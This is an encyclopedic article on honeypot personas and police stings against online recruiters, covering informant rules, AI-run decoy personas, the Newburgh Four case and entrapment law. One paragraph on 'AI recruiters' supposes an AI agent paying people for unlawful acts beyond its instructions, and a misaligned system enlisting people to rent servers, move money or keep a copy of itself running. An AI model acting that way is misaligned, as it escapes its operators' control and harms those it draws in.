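# Honeypot personas and sting operations against online recruiters

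## What honeypot personas and stings are

A honeypot persona is a false identity maintained to attract and record approaches from people or computer systems with illicit aims. A sting is an operation that gives a target a staged opportunity to commit a crime and records the response. The two often go together, as when a detective posing online as a teenager agrees to meet an adult who has been writing to her, but either can exist alone. Police who leave a bait car on a street with a car-theft problem run a sting without a persona, and researchers who use fake job-seekers to study fraud maintain personas without arresting anyone.

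The word "honeypot" comes from network security, where it means a decoy computer that defenders set up to watch attackers probe it. *Deploying South African Social Honeypots on Twitter* (2018) recounts how researchers later applied the idea to social media profiles, mostly to catch spammers and automated accounts. One team ran 60 such profiles on Twitter for seven months. Police were using deception long before that, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which writes guides for police departments, dates the modern American sting to the 1970s, when officers opened false storefronts and bought stolen goods from thieves.

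### Informants, undercover agents and people who only watch

An informant is a private person who reports to the authorities from inside a group, often for pay or leniency, while an undercover agent is an employee of the authorities. U.S. rules treat the two separately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992) define an undercover employee as someone who works for the FBI, or for another police agency under FBI direction, and who hides that connection with a cover identity. These guidelines do not cover operations that use informants unless an undercover employee also takes part. Informants have their own guidelines, and the FBI official Stephen Laycock sent a revised version to the Attorney General in December 2020 in *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*. The revised version uses the term "confidential human source"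 for an individual who the FBI believes is providing useful and credible information, from whom it expects more, and whose identity or link to the Bureau needs to be kept confidential.

British law puts both groups in one category, the "covert human intelligence source", regardless of who employs them. Under the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), a person becomes such a source by forming, maintaining or using a relationship to gather information while keeping the other party unaware of that purpose. A child whom the authorities send into a shop once to buy alcohol probably does not qualify. But if the shopkeeper sells to children only after getting to know them, an operative who befriends the shopkeeper over several visits does qualify.

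Whether a target first deals with an informant or an agent affects how much anyone can later learn about how the case began. A secret FBI counterterrorism manual from April 2015, described in The Intercept's *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm the Internet Seeking Contact With Terrorists* (2017), allowed informants unlimited contact with a target during an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that the FBI can open on a loose tip. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the outlet that stings often have a "shady portion" before the official operation, when an informant works on the target. An agent then takes over and meets someone who seems ready to offend, and a record that starts with the agent's first message doesn't show how the target reached that point.

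Passive monitoring means reading or watching without forming a relationship. The boundary is fine online, and the Home Office uses examples to explain it. An officer does not form a relationship by registering on a website under a false name, or by following a range of accounts and occasionally liking a post. If the officer asks to join a suspect's closed group to watch it, the force will probably need a surveillance authorisation. If the officer has to talk to people in the group, the force needs an authorisation for a covert source.

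The FBI's manual was more permissive. Employees could not chat with someone outside an investigation to gather intelligence on that person, but they could post and converse without limit to "build bona fides", or make a false identity credible. They could open an investigation if those conversations turned up someone of interest. An FBI spokesperson told The Intercept that undercover employees may monitor a forum only if it is already linked to an investigation, and that they may not go there to bait people.

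### What makes an operation a sting

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing finds four elements in nearly all stings: an opportunity or enticement to commit a crime, a likely offender or group that the police target, some form of deception, and a "gotcha" moment when the police reveal themselves and make arrests. The police may use an opportunity that already exists or create one. In one case, an officer sat in a courtroom where judges revoked driving licences and told a colleague in the parking lot whom to watch for, and the colleague arrested anyone who then got into a car to drive away. In New York, police left unattended bags in the subway and arrested people who took them.

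When police create more of the opportunity for a crime, it becomes harder to tell whether the target was already willing to commit it. The sociologist Gary Marx, quoted in The Appeal's *The Dangers of Police Created Crime* (2020), saw a profound difference between finding out whether a suspect is breaking the law and finding out whether someone can be induced to break it. Lawyers call willingness before the first contact predisposition. Entrapment is inducing someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed, and the legal tests for it vary.

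Civilians also run stings. Watford (2026), in *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks*, reported on Americans who target suspected child abusers this way, and on law enforcement officials who warn that these stings can jeopardise criminal investigations. Private firms sell tools for stings to police. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real, It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described one such firm, Massive Blue, which offers AI-run personas that can text suspects and meet them on social media. The product had led to no known arrests by the summer before the article appeared. Police have since made an arrest using a partly synthetic persona, though not necessarily one from Massive Blue. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reported the case, in which a school maintenance worker tried to meet a fictitious 15-year-old boy.

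### Decoy recruiters, decoy recruits and decoy venues

Operations against recruitment come in three arrangements, which differ in whom the authorities deceive.

A decoy recruiter poses as a recruiter or accomplice to deceive someone who might join. Khurrum Wahid, a defence lawyer in many American national security cases, told The Intercept that young people go online and become "almost smitten" with someone who seems knowledgeable and who often turns out to be an informant or undercover officer.

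A decoy recruit reverses the roles by posing as someone open to recruitment in order to deceive the recruiter. A fake victim works similarly. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) presents a system that impersonates job-seekers to deceive fraudsters who pose as company recruiters, promise $250 to $500 a day for simple online tasks, and then take the victim's deposits. These fraudsters want money rather than accomplices, but they approach strangers with an offer, which is the behaviour a decoy recruit is meant to expose.

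A decoy venue is a forum, market or messaging service that the authorities secretly run, and it deceives everyone who uses it. The FBI's 1992 rules provided for an offline version called a "proprietary", a business that the Bureau secretly owns or controls.

Results from one arrangement are weak evidence about another, mainly because a different party chooses whom to approach. With a decoy recruiter, the police decide whom to approach and what to offer, so the results show how those people respond to a police offer, not how many real recruiters were active nearby. A decoy recruit has to wait for a recruiter to make contact. If none does, there may be no recruiters nearby, or they may have examined the persona and rejected it, and the operator cannot easily tell which. A decoy recruiter also has to fool only an inexperienced recruit, whereas a decoy recruit has to fool a recruiter who may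 vet newcomers for a living. A venue involves little persuasion. It can show how much traffic passes and between whom, including bystanders, but not whether any of those users would have answered a stranger's approach.

The same caution applies to decoy recruits. Pitumpe and Rahmati's system tried 7,028 numbers that the public or the research team had flagged, and 1,901 people engaged with it. That is about 37 percent after excluding the 1,944 numbers with which it could not start a conversation, often because the phone was off or the line was a landline. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports that a similar project got answers to 48.7 percent of its opening messages. Both rates are high for cold contact, apparently because the fraudsters message in bulk and treat any reply as a possible victim. They carried on even though the fake job-seekers were replying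 to messages sent to other people. A recruiter who keeps track of whom he has approached, and wonders how a stranger got his number, would be much harder to engage.

### One operation from start to finish

Suppose a British police force wants to find whoever is using a messaging app to pay young men to set fire to parked vans.

An officer begins by inventing a person, such as Callum, 23, who lost a warehouse job in the autumn, drives an old hatchback and is behind on his rent. The officer writes these details down so that Callum's answers stay consistent from month to month. For some weeks Callum follows local accounts and likes a few posts, which the Home Office does not regard as forming a relationship with anyone. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) did similar work on a larger scale, building 37 fake victims for an AI system that talks to investment fraudsters.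 Each "honey-persona" had fixed facts, such as a birth date, a job, a family and finances, as well as rules for its behaviour (lonely, trusting, slow to open up) and synthetic selfies. The researchers combined common names with large cities so that no persona would match a real person.

The persona waits for the other side to make first contact. Callum has posted in a public group that he is looking for cash work, and a stranger who calls himself R sends a greeting. Spokoyny and colleagues also waited for strangers to write first, while their system reposted and liked content to attract their attention. In the exchange they describe at length, a supposed Ukrainian beautician complimented the persona's posts on day 0 and had asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram by day 5. The officer needs authorisation before Callum answers R, because the reply starts a relationship with a hidden purpose.

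The conversation runs for two weeks. R asks where Callum lives, whether he drives, and whether he has a photo. The officer replies at hours when an unemployed 23-year-old would be awake. If colleagues take shifts as Callum, the authorisation has to identify each of them. Software can draft some of the replies. In Siadati and colleagues' project, the human operators accepted about 70 percent of the language model's drafts.

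The staged opportunity comes next, when Callum mentions that he is free on Friday and needs the money. The police have staged only an available recruit, and R proposes the fire and names a price. If the force had used a decoy recruiter, the officer would have played R, described the van and waited to see whether a real Callum said yes. Much of the argument over stings is about whether the police or the suspect proposes the crime.

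R commits himself by sending an address, a picture of the van and half the fee. The officer saves the messages, times and account details, and colleagues warn the van's owner. Wahid noted that online cases generally leave logs of every conversation, whereas an informant at a meeting in person can switch off the recorder.

If the payment leads to a named person the police can reach, they arrest R. If it leads to an account abroad, they may instead report R's wording, handles and payment route to the messaging company and other police forces. The persona has served its purpose in either case, but the Center's definition of a sting requires the arrest.

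### What a persona is for

Whether Callum's operation succeeded depends on what the force wanted from it. A persona can serve prosecution, early warning or the spread of distrust.

A sting prosecution succeeds when it convicts someone who would have offended without police help. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Deception Techniques and Tools* reports conviction rates of 70 to 95 percent for stings, though conviction rates are a cruder measure of success. Of 27 police projects that used stings, only about half reported a fall in the crime they targeted. The fall was usually brief, and every project that reported one had combined the sting with other measures.

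Early warning succeeds when the operator learns of a recruitment effort soon enough for someone to act, even if the case never reaches court. Police in Lauderhill, Florida, once ran a sting to understand a street drug market rather than make arrests, then used what they learned to redevelop the area. Pitumpe and Rahmati also produced information of this kind, consisting of 29,209 messages and 354 cryptocurrency wallets through which they estimate that victims lost about $12.3 million. The important measures are how many real campaigns reach a persona, how quickly they do so, and how many false alarms come with them. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all approaches that come from the kind of actor the operator is looking for. If that share is tiny, even a careful operator will spend most of their time on unrelated spam.

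Distrust works as a deterrent when people hold back because anyone they meet might be a decoy. RANE's *Using Sting Operations Against Jihadists* (2015) argued that stings deter would-be terrorists from contacting real militants, which leaves them without training or heavy weapons. The claim is plausible, but RANE offered it as a judgement about psychology, not a measurement. The firmest figure on publicity comes from stings against gun dealers. In a study that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Negative Features of Sting Operations* cites, stings in Chicago coincided with a 46 percent fall in illegal handgun availability over 12 months, while similar stings in Gary, Indiana, had no effect. Chicago had publicised its operation widely, but it had also sued dealers and suspended licences, so fear of decoys can explain only part of the fall.

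These aims conflict. Early warning depends on recruiters believing in the persona, but they must doubt it for distrust to spread, and a trial may reveal how the police built it. The number of personas doesn't measure progress on any of the three aims, although staff received credit under the FBI's manual for hours online, postings made and personas created. According to the same manual, resources were wasted on investigating the FBI's own online identities.

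An AI recruiter is an AI system that enlists people for illicit tasks, and the term covers three situations. First, a human criminal may use a model to write to thousands of candidates and manage those who answer. The intent is the human's, and an investigator who traces the payments should reach a person. Second, an AI agent given a lawful goal may exceed its instructions by paying someone to do something unlawful to achieve it, perhaps without its operator's knowledge. Third, a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may seek people to help it reach those goals, for instance by renting servers, moving money or keeping a copy of it running. All three could look identical to Callum, since each arrives as a friendly message offering paid work. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the chat, especially from whoever operates the account and the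 model behind it.

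## Terrorism stings in the United States since 2001

In most American terrorism stings, an informant or undercover employee poses as a recruiter for al-Qaeda, Islamic State or a similar group and offers the target a part in its work. The FBI had used stings against suspected terrorists before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they multiplied afterwards. In *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing "Homegrown Terrorism"*, Aziz (2023) counted at least 290 federal sting cases against Muslim defendants alone between 2001 and 2021.

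### How FBI practice changed

In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi restricted FBI undercover work after the abuses of COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt domestic political groups. The former FBI agent Michael German says that from then until 2001 the rules kept informants from urging suspects to commit crimes and reserved stings for people already capable of terrorism. He thinks that if an agent in the 1990s had proposed the kind of operation that is now common, the Bureau would have sent that agent for psychological counselling.

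For *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* (2019), the legal scholar Jesse Norris interviewed 37 people who knew the cases well, including 24 attorneys, ten experts, two former FBI agents and a former informant. Because few of them had worked inside the FBI, the interviews are better evidence of the pressures on agents than of how often agents gave in to them.

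The pressure to run stings began when counterterrorism budgets grew sharply, the FBI moved many agents into the field, and officials resolved to stop plots at the earliest possible point. "Preventive prosecution" came to mean charging people before they had a plan of their own, because they might one day form one. New guidelines dropped the earlier limits on undercover operations. Agents whose whole job was to find terrorists were under pressure to find some, and one expert compared them to people who have only a hammer and so treat everything as a nail.

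The Bureau also recruited thousands of informants in Muslim communities. Some earned more than $200,000, and others worked to avoid a criminal charge or deportation. A former informant told Norris that handlers more often relied on threats, such as to tell a man's wife about his affair. An informant under such a threat gains little by reporting that nobody at the mosque is dangerous. In BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, the journalist Trevor Aaronson puts the number of paid informants at about 15,000.

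Stings became more theatrical as prosecutors learned what juries wanted. At first the authorities thought it too risky to hand out fake bombs, in case a suspect slipped away and carried out a real attack. The Liberty City Seven prosecution then resulted in mistrials. A former agent told Norris that the FBI responded by adding "bells and whistles", including fake bombs with a button for the suspect to press.

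Online work changed how agents found their targets, and the FBI's 2015 manual gave them wide latitude to do it. In the pattern Aziz describes, a young man posts extremist views, and informants or undercover agents befriend him and lead him into a plot they devised. Prosecutors later show the jury his old posts as evidence of predisposition. Such an operation can start from speech alone, most of it protected by law.

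### The Newburgh Four

The case critics cite most often, *U.S. v. Cromitie*, began offline, and its record is unusually full because the FBI filmed much of it. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, reconstructed the operation meeting by meeting in her ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case (McMahon, 2011).

Shahed Hussain, an informant with a long history of fraud and of lying to courts and agencies, was assigned to find potential terrorists in mosques north of New York City. On 13 June 2008, James Cromitie approached him in the car park of a mosque in Newburgh. Cromitie worked at Walmart and had a record of drug arrests but no violence. He falsely told Hussain that his father came from Kabul and that he had visited Afghanistan three times. He later claimed, also falsely, that he had spent 15 years in prison for shooting a drug dealer's son. According to Hussain, Cromitie also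 said that he wanted to die a martyr and to "do something to America". In July, Hussain claimed to belong to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group, and Cromitie asked to join.

Nobody recorded the first five meetings. The only evidence of them is Hussain's testimony and the notes his FBI handler, Agent Fuller, took from him afterwards. The Bureau opened an investigation in September without checking Cromitie's stories, though a search would have shown he had no passport.

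Recording began on 12 October. Fuller had told Hussain to get Cromitie to repeat his earlier statements, but Cromitie was less keen on tape. When Hussain told him that Islam required violence against unbelievers, Cromitie answered that dying would change nothing. A week later he said he didn't want to go to Afghanistan. Hussain had more success getting him to talk against Jews, though Hussain started some of that talk himself. Over the next two months, in at least ten meetings, Cromitie said that he hated Jews and would like to "get a synagogue". Yet he did nothing whenever Hussain asked him to choose a target, find recruits or buy guns. In December he said, "Maybe my mission hasn't come yet."

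Hussain then switched from talk of paradise to material rewards. He promised Cromitie his BMW once a mission was complete and offered cash, without effect. On 18 December Hussain left the country for two months. During his absence, Fuller told airport security officials that Cromitie was unlikely to act without the informant's support. When Hussain returned, Cromitie confirmed this, saying he had "just dropped everything".

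At about this point, McMahon found, Hussain offered Cromitie as much as $250,000, although the FBI had authorised only $5,000 per person. Hussain controlled the recorder and left no tape of the offer, but he reminded Cromitie of it in a later recording. The money pleased Cromitie far more than the promise of heaven had. He went with Hussain to look over Stewart air base, near Newburgh, talked eagerly about blowing up the planes, and then avoided Hussain for six weeks. FBI staff wrote that he might be making money from marijuana, having second thoughts, or unable to find lookouts, and concluded that the investigation had gone cold.

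On 5 April 2009 Cromitie got back in touch. He had lost his job and was so short of money that he had sold the camera Hussain bought him for surveillance. He still did not want to die, but he agreed to plant bombs and spoke with relish about carrying them into a synagogue. Within weeks he brought in three lookouts, David Williams, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen. All three were poor and had histories of petty crime and drugs, and doctors had diagnosed Payen with schizophrenia. Hussain had pressed Cromitie to find partners partly for a practical reason and partly because a person cannot commit conspiracy with a government informant alone.

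The FBI chose the targets and supplied fake bombs and missiles, phones, maps, cars and a gun. It kept the weapons in Connecticut so that crossing the state line to see them would make the plot a federal crime. It also added a missile attack on aircraft to the plot, an offence that carries at least 25 years in prison. On 20 May Hussain drove the four to the Riverdale district of the Bronx. He armed the bombs himself because Cromitie couldn't work out how, and officers arrested the men after Cromitie had put the bombs in place.

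Prosecutors said the defendants had spent months scouting targets and securing what they believed were explosives and a missile, according to an Associated Press account in Israel National News. That description loosely fits Cromitie, if his drive around the air base in February counts as scouting, but not the other three, who joined about a month before the arrests.

A jury convicted all four in October 2010. The defence argued that the government had created the criminal and then manufactured the crime. McMahon saw "some truth" in that but refused to dismiss the charges. She thought the FBI would have failed in its duty if it had ignored Hussain's first reports. She found that the government had been persistent but not coercive, and she gave most weight to Cromitie's return in April, when he sought out a man he believed to be a terrorist. At sentencing in 2011 she gave each man the 25-year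 minimum and said that only the government could have made a terrorist out of Cromitie. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2013, though one judge, Dennis Jacobs, favoured overturning Cromitie's.

Twelve years after the sentencing, McMahon (2023) granted the other three early release in *United States v. Williams*. In harsher language than before, she called the defendants "hapless, easily manipulated and penurious petty criminals" and wrote that FBI reports showed the Bureau and prosecutors knew, as they planned the sting, that the missiles would determine the sentence. In January 2024, she cut Cromitie's term to time served plus 90 days in *United States of America v. James Cromitie* (McMahon, 2024). The government had objected that he had been in the scheme far longer than the others, had recruited them and had planted the devices. She answered that he had broken no law in those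 extra months and had spent part of them hiding from Hussain.

In 2011 she had declined to decide why Cromitie went silent because the reason did not affect whether the FBI's conduct was unconstitutional, but it did affect whether a 25-year sentence was just. The releases left the convictions in place, and she still called Cromitie's agreement to take part heinous. She wrote that 15 years was at the upper end of what she would have given him if the law had let her choose.

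McMahon also wrote that, as far as she could tell, the government had run no such operation since the trial. She may be right about stings that combined a large sum of cash with a sentence fixed in advance, but other stings continued. Aziz lists a later case from the same federal district, in which the defendant argued entrapment and a jury convicted him in 2019 or later.

### How many cases resembled Newburgh

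Norris had tried to answer this with the sociologist Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015). Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk built a database of 580 terrorism prosecutions since the attacks, of all ideologies, and found an informant or undercover agent in 317. They then checked each of the 317 for 20 signs of possible entrapment. BuzzFeed News listed the six that they treated as central:

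- The defendant had no previous involvement with terrorism.
- The government proposed the crime.
- Someone had to pressure or persuade the defendant to take part.
- The government offered money or another incentive.
- The defendant was reluctant.
- The government directed the criminal acts instead of letting events take their course.

Cromitie's case had all six central signs. Only 53 of the 317 cases had none of the 20 signs, and the other 264 averaged 5.3 signs, including 2.5 of the central six. Cases involving a specific plan of attack had significantly more signs than the rest, perhaps because a plot needs targets, weapons and transport, and the government often provided them.

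These figures support the statement that most informant cases showed some sign of entrapment, but they don't show that most resembled the Newburgh case. Norris later estimated that about 30 percent had numerous signs, which is a better measure of how many did. Even in those cases, a sign is a fact or allegation that a defence lawyer could use, not a court's finding. Some signs are weak evidence alone, such as a lack of previous involvement with terrorism, which is true of every first-time attacker, including those who never met an informant. An offer that rises each time the target hesitates is much stronger evidence.

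Aaronson's 2011 count is narrower. According to BuzzFeed News, he found that prosecutors had charged 158 defendants after FBI stings, and that 49 of them (31 percent) had joined plots instigated by an agent provocateur, an informant who pushes others into crime. The match with Norris's 30 percent is partly chance, since Aaronson asked who led the plot and Norris counted many kinds of signs, but neither figure suggests that Newburgh was an isolated case.

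Aziz built the largest database, with 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021. At least 290 of them involved a sting. In those cases, only 36 defendants or groups of defendants raised an entrapment defence before or during trial, and none succeeded. Norris, however, writes that the defence influenced acquittals in a few cases.

The totals differ because the researchers counted different things. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk covered about 13 years and included right-wing and left-wing defendants, while Aziz covered 20 years and only Muslim defendants. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's 317 cases include any prosecution with an informant or undercover agent, a broader category than stings. The difference between their 55 percent and Aziz's figure of at least 45 percent therefore doesn't show that stings became rarer.

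All three counts cover only people whom prosecutors charged, so they leave out everyone who refused an informant, walked away or reported him to the police. Without knowing how many people did so, nobody can tell how much agreeing reveals about a person. Agreeing would mark a man as unusual if 95 of every 100 men whom informants approached had refused, but if most men with unpaid bills and a grievance had agreed, the offer would explain their consent better than anything unusual about them.

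### Whether the stings prevented attacks

The FBI defends stings as an alternative to waiting for a suspect to attack. Michael Steinbach, then head of its Counterterrorism Division, told BuzzFeed News that the Bureau lacked the time and resources to follow a suspect until he acted "at a time and place of his choosing". In a sting, agents choose the time and place and give the suspect a bomb that can't explode. If he tries to detonate it, prosecutors can put him in prison before he hurts anyone.

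Some targets may also have been looking for accomplices before the FBI found them. Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, gave the example of Tarik Shah, a jazz bassist and martial arts teacher from New York, and Shah's friend Rafiq Sabir, a doctor. Soufan said there was intelligence that both men were trying to reach al-Qaeda. A first informant got little from Shah. A second took bass lessons from him, recorded their conversations for more than two years and introduced him to Soufan, who was posing as an al-Qaeda recruiter. Prosecutors charged that Shah swore allegiance and agreed to train fighters for $1,000 a week. Shah, who had trained nobody, pleaded guilty in 2007.

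Shah's case had all six central signs of entrapment, as Cromitie's did. If Soufan's intelligence was sound, these signs cannot distinguish a man who was seeking al-Qaeda from one who was showing off to a rich acquaintance. Evidence from before the first contact would distinguish them, but no trial tested that evidence in Shah's case, and the FBI had only what Hussain told it in Cromitie's.

A broader defence of the stings is that anyone who says yes to a false recruiter would have said yes to a real one. In the Newburgh case, the government argued at sentencing that the men were dangerous because they were willing to submit to someone they took for a terrorist, whether or not they could have carried out an attack alone, or even wanted to. Norris replies that no terrorist recruiter is known to have targeted a reluctant, inept man and kept raising the offer. He also cites the terrorism scholar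 Marc Sageman's claim that investigators have found no highly active recruiters of the kind the FBI feared.

On 3 May 2015 Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and wounded a guard before police killed them. Simpson had been in contact online with both a real recruiter, Junaid Hussain, a Briton with Islamic State in Syria, and an undercover FBI employee. The employee had written "Tear up Texas" to him days before the attack and was in a car near the gunmen when the shooting began. The FBI has said that it did not know of the plan in advance.

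The FBI had looked into other attackers before they struck. Agents interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011 after a warning from Russia and closed the matter. Two years later, he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. The Bureau also investigated Omar Mateen for about ten months in 2013 and 2014. After he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, James Comey, then the FBI director, said that agents had introduced confidential sources to him. Soufan cites Boston as a reason to test people who seem to be moving toward violence, and a sting might have exposed Tsarnaev. Mateen's case supports that argument less well, because informants did meet him and agents still closed the case. There is also no public count of the people whom the FBI looked into, left alone and never had cause to arrest.

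Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk estimated that about 9 percent of all jihadi prosecutions, and 5 percent of those involving an informant, had probably stopped a genuine threat. Their database held 317 informant cases across all ideologies, so the 5 percent amounts to fewer than 16 cases. A defender of stings could still call the programme worthwhile, given how many people Mateen killed by himself, while a critic could ask whether quieter methods would have caught the same few. The estimate can't settle the matter because it rests on a judgement about what each defendant would have done if left alone, which is the point in dispute.

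Nobody can rerun a case without the informant, but the Newburgh case came close by accident. Cromitie did nothing towards an attack during the nine weeks that Hussain was abroad. During his later six-week silence, he made no known attempt to find other militants, and he then returned for money to Hussain, the one supposed terrorist he knew. McMahon concluded that without the sting Cromitie would probably have lived out his life in Newburgh, in and out of jail for petty offences. Withdrawing the informant for a while and watching the target would be an easy test, although a few idle weeks can't prove that someone will never act. The FBI had the result of one such test in February 2009, before Hussain made his largest offer.

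A recent online case looks very different. At the end of 2025, federal prosecutors in North Carolina charged Christian Sturdivant, who was 18, with attempting to support Islamic State. They alleged that he told an undercover online employee, who he thought belonged to the group, that he was planning an attack with knives and hammers on New Year's Eve. If the allegations are right, Sturdivant supplied the idea, the target and the weapons, and the employee mainly listened. Few of the signs that Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk looked for would apply. The case also weakens the argument, which helped Cromitie, that he was harmless partly because he could not arm a bomb, since a knife attack does not require that skill.

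Investigators have options between leaving suspects alone and building them a bomb. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk recommend more passive surveillance and requiring agents to reasonably suspect criminal activity before they try to induce a crime. Soufan would keep the stings but add "some kind of an off ramp", offering the people caught rehabilitation rather than long sentences alone.

### Effects on Muslim communities

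In a 2018 study that Norris summarises, he and Grol-Prokopczyk found that non-white Muslims, and Black Muslims in particular, experienced more entrapment than white Muslims and non-Muslims facing terrorism charges. In another study, they found that entrapment claims from right-wing defendants were much rarer and alleged milder abuses. The Newburgh case fits the pattern, since all four defendants were Black converts and the FBI sent Hussain to mosques that served mostly Black Muslims.

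Stings increased after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which a right-wing extremist carried out, and again after September 2001, but strong entrapment claims increased only after 2001. Public pressure after a massacre therefore can't be the whole explanation for that increase. The two researchers suggest that new money, new informants, the doctrine of prevention and a greater readiness to override Muslims' rights all contributed, though their data could not show how much each did.

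Some agents held crude beliefs about Islam. The FBI used training materials built on stereotypes, and a former agent told Norris that they had been in use for 11 years without objection. Many agents worked from a "conveyor belt" model, in which a man who sympathises with radicals will in time turn violent. German thinks this led them to see it as their duty to push such a man along to find out whether he would. The model fails because people who sympathise with terrorists outnumber terrorists by thousands to one. In 2010 the British think tank Demos, cited by BuzzFeed News, profiled 58 Islamist terrorists, interviewed 20 radical Muslims and found no simple predictor of violence.

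Steinbach denied that the Bureau neglected the far right and said that it set its priorities through a yearly review of intelligence. At the time of his interview, the think tank New America had counted 48 killings by right-wing extremists and 26 by jihadis since September 2001. Critics took these figures as evidence of misplaced effort, but they are also roughly what one would expect if the effort against jihadis had worked.

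The stings made angry conversation risky for Muslims who had no thought of violence. An interviewee told Norris that agents welcomed this, because nobody can discuss a violent plan if every Muslim suspects that the person he is talking to may be an informant. The same suspicion makes it unsafe to discuss a war, a sermon or a grievance, and Aziz shows that prosecutors do use such talk in court. A former agent doubted that his colleagues had deterrence in mind, because terrorists were "pretty suspicious already". If he is right, much of the new distrust fell on people who had never needed to be suspicious.

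It is uncertain whether this made the country less safe. Demos warned that targeting the wrong people breeds resentment, and Norris thinks entrapment could raise the risk of terrorism, but neither measured how many Muslims stopped calling the police or avoided their mosque. The harm to families is easier to document. Tarik Shah's mother, Marlene Jenkins, told BuzzFeed News she feared that after prison her son would be under constant surveillance and unable to find work as a music teacher.

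## When a sting becomes entrapment

The judge in the Newburgh case thought that only the government could have made a terrorist out of James Cromitie, but she let his conviction stand. A Canadian or English judge who agreed with her might have halted the prosecution. American, Canadian and English courts all object when the state creates a crime in order to punish it, but they differ over how to tell whether it has done so and what should then happen to the defendant.

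### Inducement and readiness

Entrapment in its full form requires that an agent of the state induced the crime and that the person who committed it was not already ready to do so.

Courts disagree about what counts as inducement. *Terrorists, Informants, and Buffoons* (Laguardia, 2013) reports that some American judges find inducement whenever the government proposed the crime, while others require an approach that creates "a substantial risk" of a law-abiding person giving in. An officer who asks a street dealer for a bag of heroin has induced a crime under the first standard, but under the second he would have to do something like beg, threaten or offer an absurd price.

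Predisposition is harder to prove because it is a state of mind. Prosecutors usually point to similar past crimes, but terrorism defendants seldom have any.

The person who induces the crime must also work for the state. A man whose friend talks him into a robbery has no entrapment claim, however hard the friend pressed him. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process* notes that the leading English judgment deals throughout with state agencies, not private individuals, which leaves the position of amateur "predator hunters" less clear.

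### The American test

American federal courts apply a "subjective" test, which focuses on the defendant's predisposition to commit the crime. If the defence shows inducement, the prosecution must prove that predisposition beyond reasonable doubt, and a jury normally decides. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant pretended to be suffering from drug withdrawal and begged Sherman to help him buy drugs. Sherman eventually gave in, and the Supreme Court found entrapment.

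In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court settled when to measure a defendant's readiness to commit a crime. In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing nude photographs of boys, which was legal at the time. Congress changed the law within three months. Postal inspectors then found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's mailing list, and from January 1985 two government agencies wrote to him, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal.

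The early letters proposed nothing illegal. A "hedonist society" sent Jacobson a questionnaire about his tastes, and a supposed lobbying group wrote about sexual freedom. The pen pal, a postal employee, claimed to share whatever interests Jacobson expressed, a tactic called "mirroring". Jacobson stopped writing to him after two letters. By March 1987 the Postal Service had been sending Jacobson mail for 26 months and had never checked whether he was getting illegal material from anyone else. Both agencies then offered him illegal pictures, and he ordered from each. When officers searched his house, they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings, but nothing else of the kind.

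The government conceded that it had induced the crime. The Court held, by five votes to four, that no rational jury could have found Jacobson predisposed to commit it before the mailings began. His earlier legal purchase was weak evidence that he would break the law, since most people obey laws they dislike. Nor did his eagerness in 1987 show much about his predisposition, because by then the government had spent more than two years telling him that he ought to have a right to such material.

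Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, answered that Jacobson had been given two chances to buy illegal pictures, took both, and asked for more. She would have judged his readiness from the moment agents first suggested a crime. If earlier contact counted, she wrote, a drug buyer could claim that an officer's description of the drug had created the urge to try it. No sharp line separates describing a temptation from creating one, but the majority hardly needed one after 26 months of government contact with Jacobson.

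The date of first contact matters a great deal in online terrorism stings, where an informant may talk to a target for months before an undercover agent takes over. Under *Jacobson*, evidence from those months can't by itself establish that the target was ready to commit the crime. The earlier evidence is often a record of lawful posts, and the Court gave little weight to a general inclination that covers lawful acts as well as crimes. Juries may give such posts more weight, and they don't have to explain their verdicts.

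The test also favours people who hesitate. The majority thought that if Jacobson had promptly accepted a simple offer, his defence would probably have been too weak to put to a jury. Accepting quickly counts as proof that a person was ready to commit the crime, even if nobody else would ever have made them the offer.

### Tests of police conduct

Under an "objective" test, a court asks whether the police's conduct would have tempted an ordinary person. English, Canadian and European judges focus mainly on police conduct but also give some consideration to the defendant.

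English law has never treated entrapment as a defence. In *R v Sang*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned that an entrapped person has still done the forbidden act and meant to do it. Lord Fraser thought entrapment was at most a reason for a lighter sentence. Later, in *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords kept that view of guilt but confirmed that a judge may "stay" the prosecution, or permanently halt it, when agents of the state brought about the crime.

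Lord Nicholls suggested, as a working guide, asking whether the police did more than present an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. He accepted plain-clothes officers hailing a taxi outside the area where its driver was licensed, but objected to an undercover officer badgering a vulnerable addict for drugs and repeatedly offering more money. The informant's treatment of Cromitie was close to the second example. Unlike the American test, the guide also lets a court compare a sting's offer with what real criminals offer. If, as Norris argues, no terrorist recruiter is known to raise his offer to a reluctant stranger, an informant who does so is not imitating a real recruiter.

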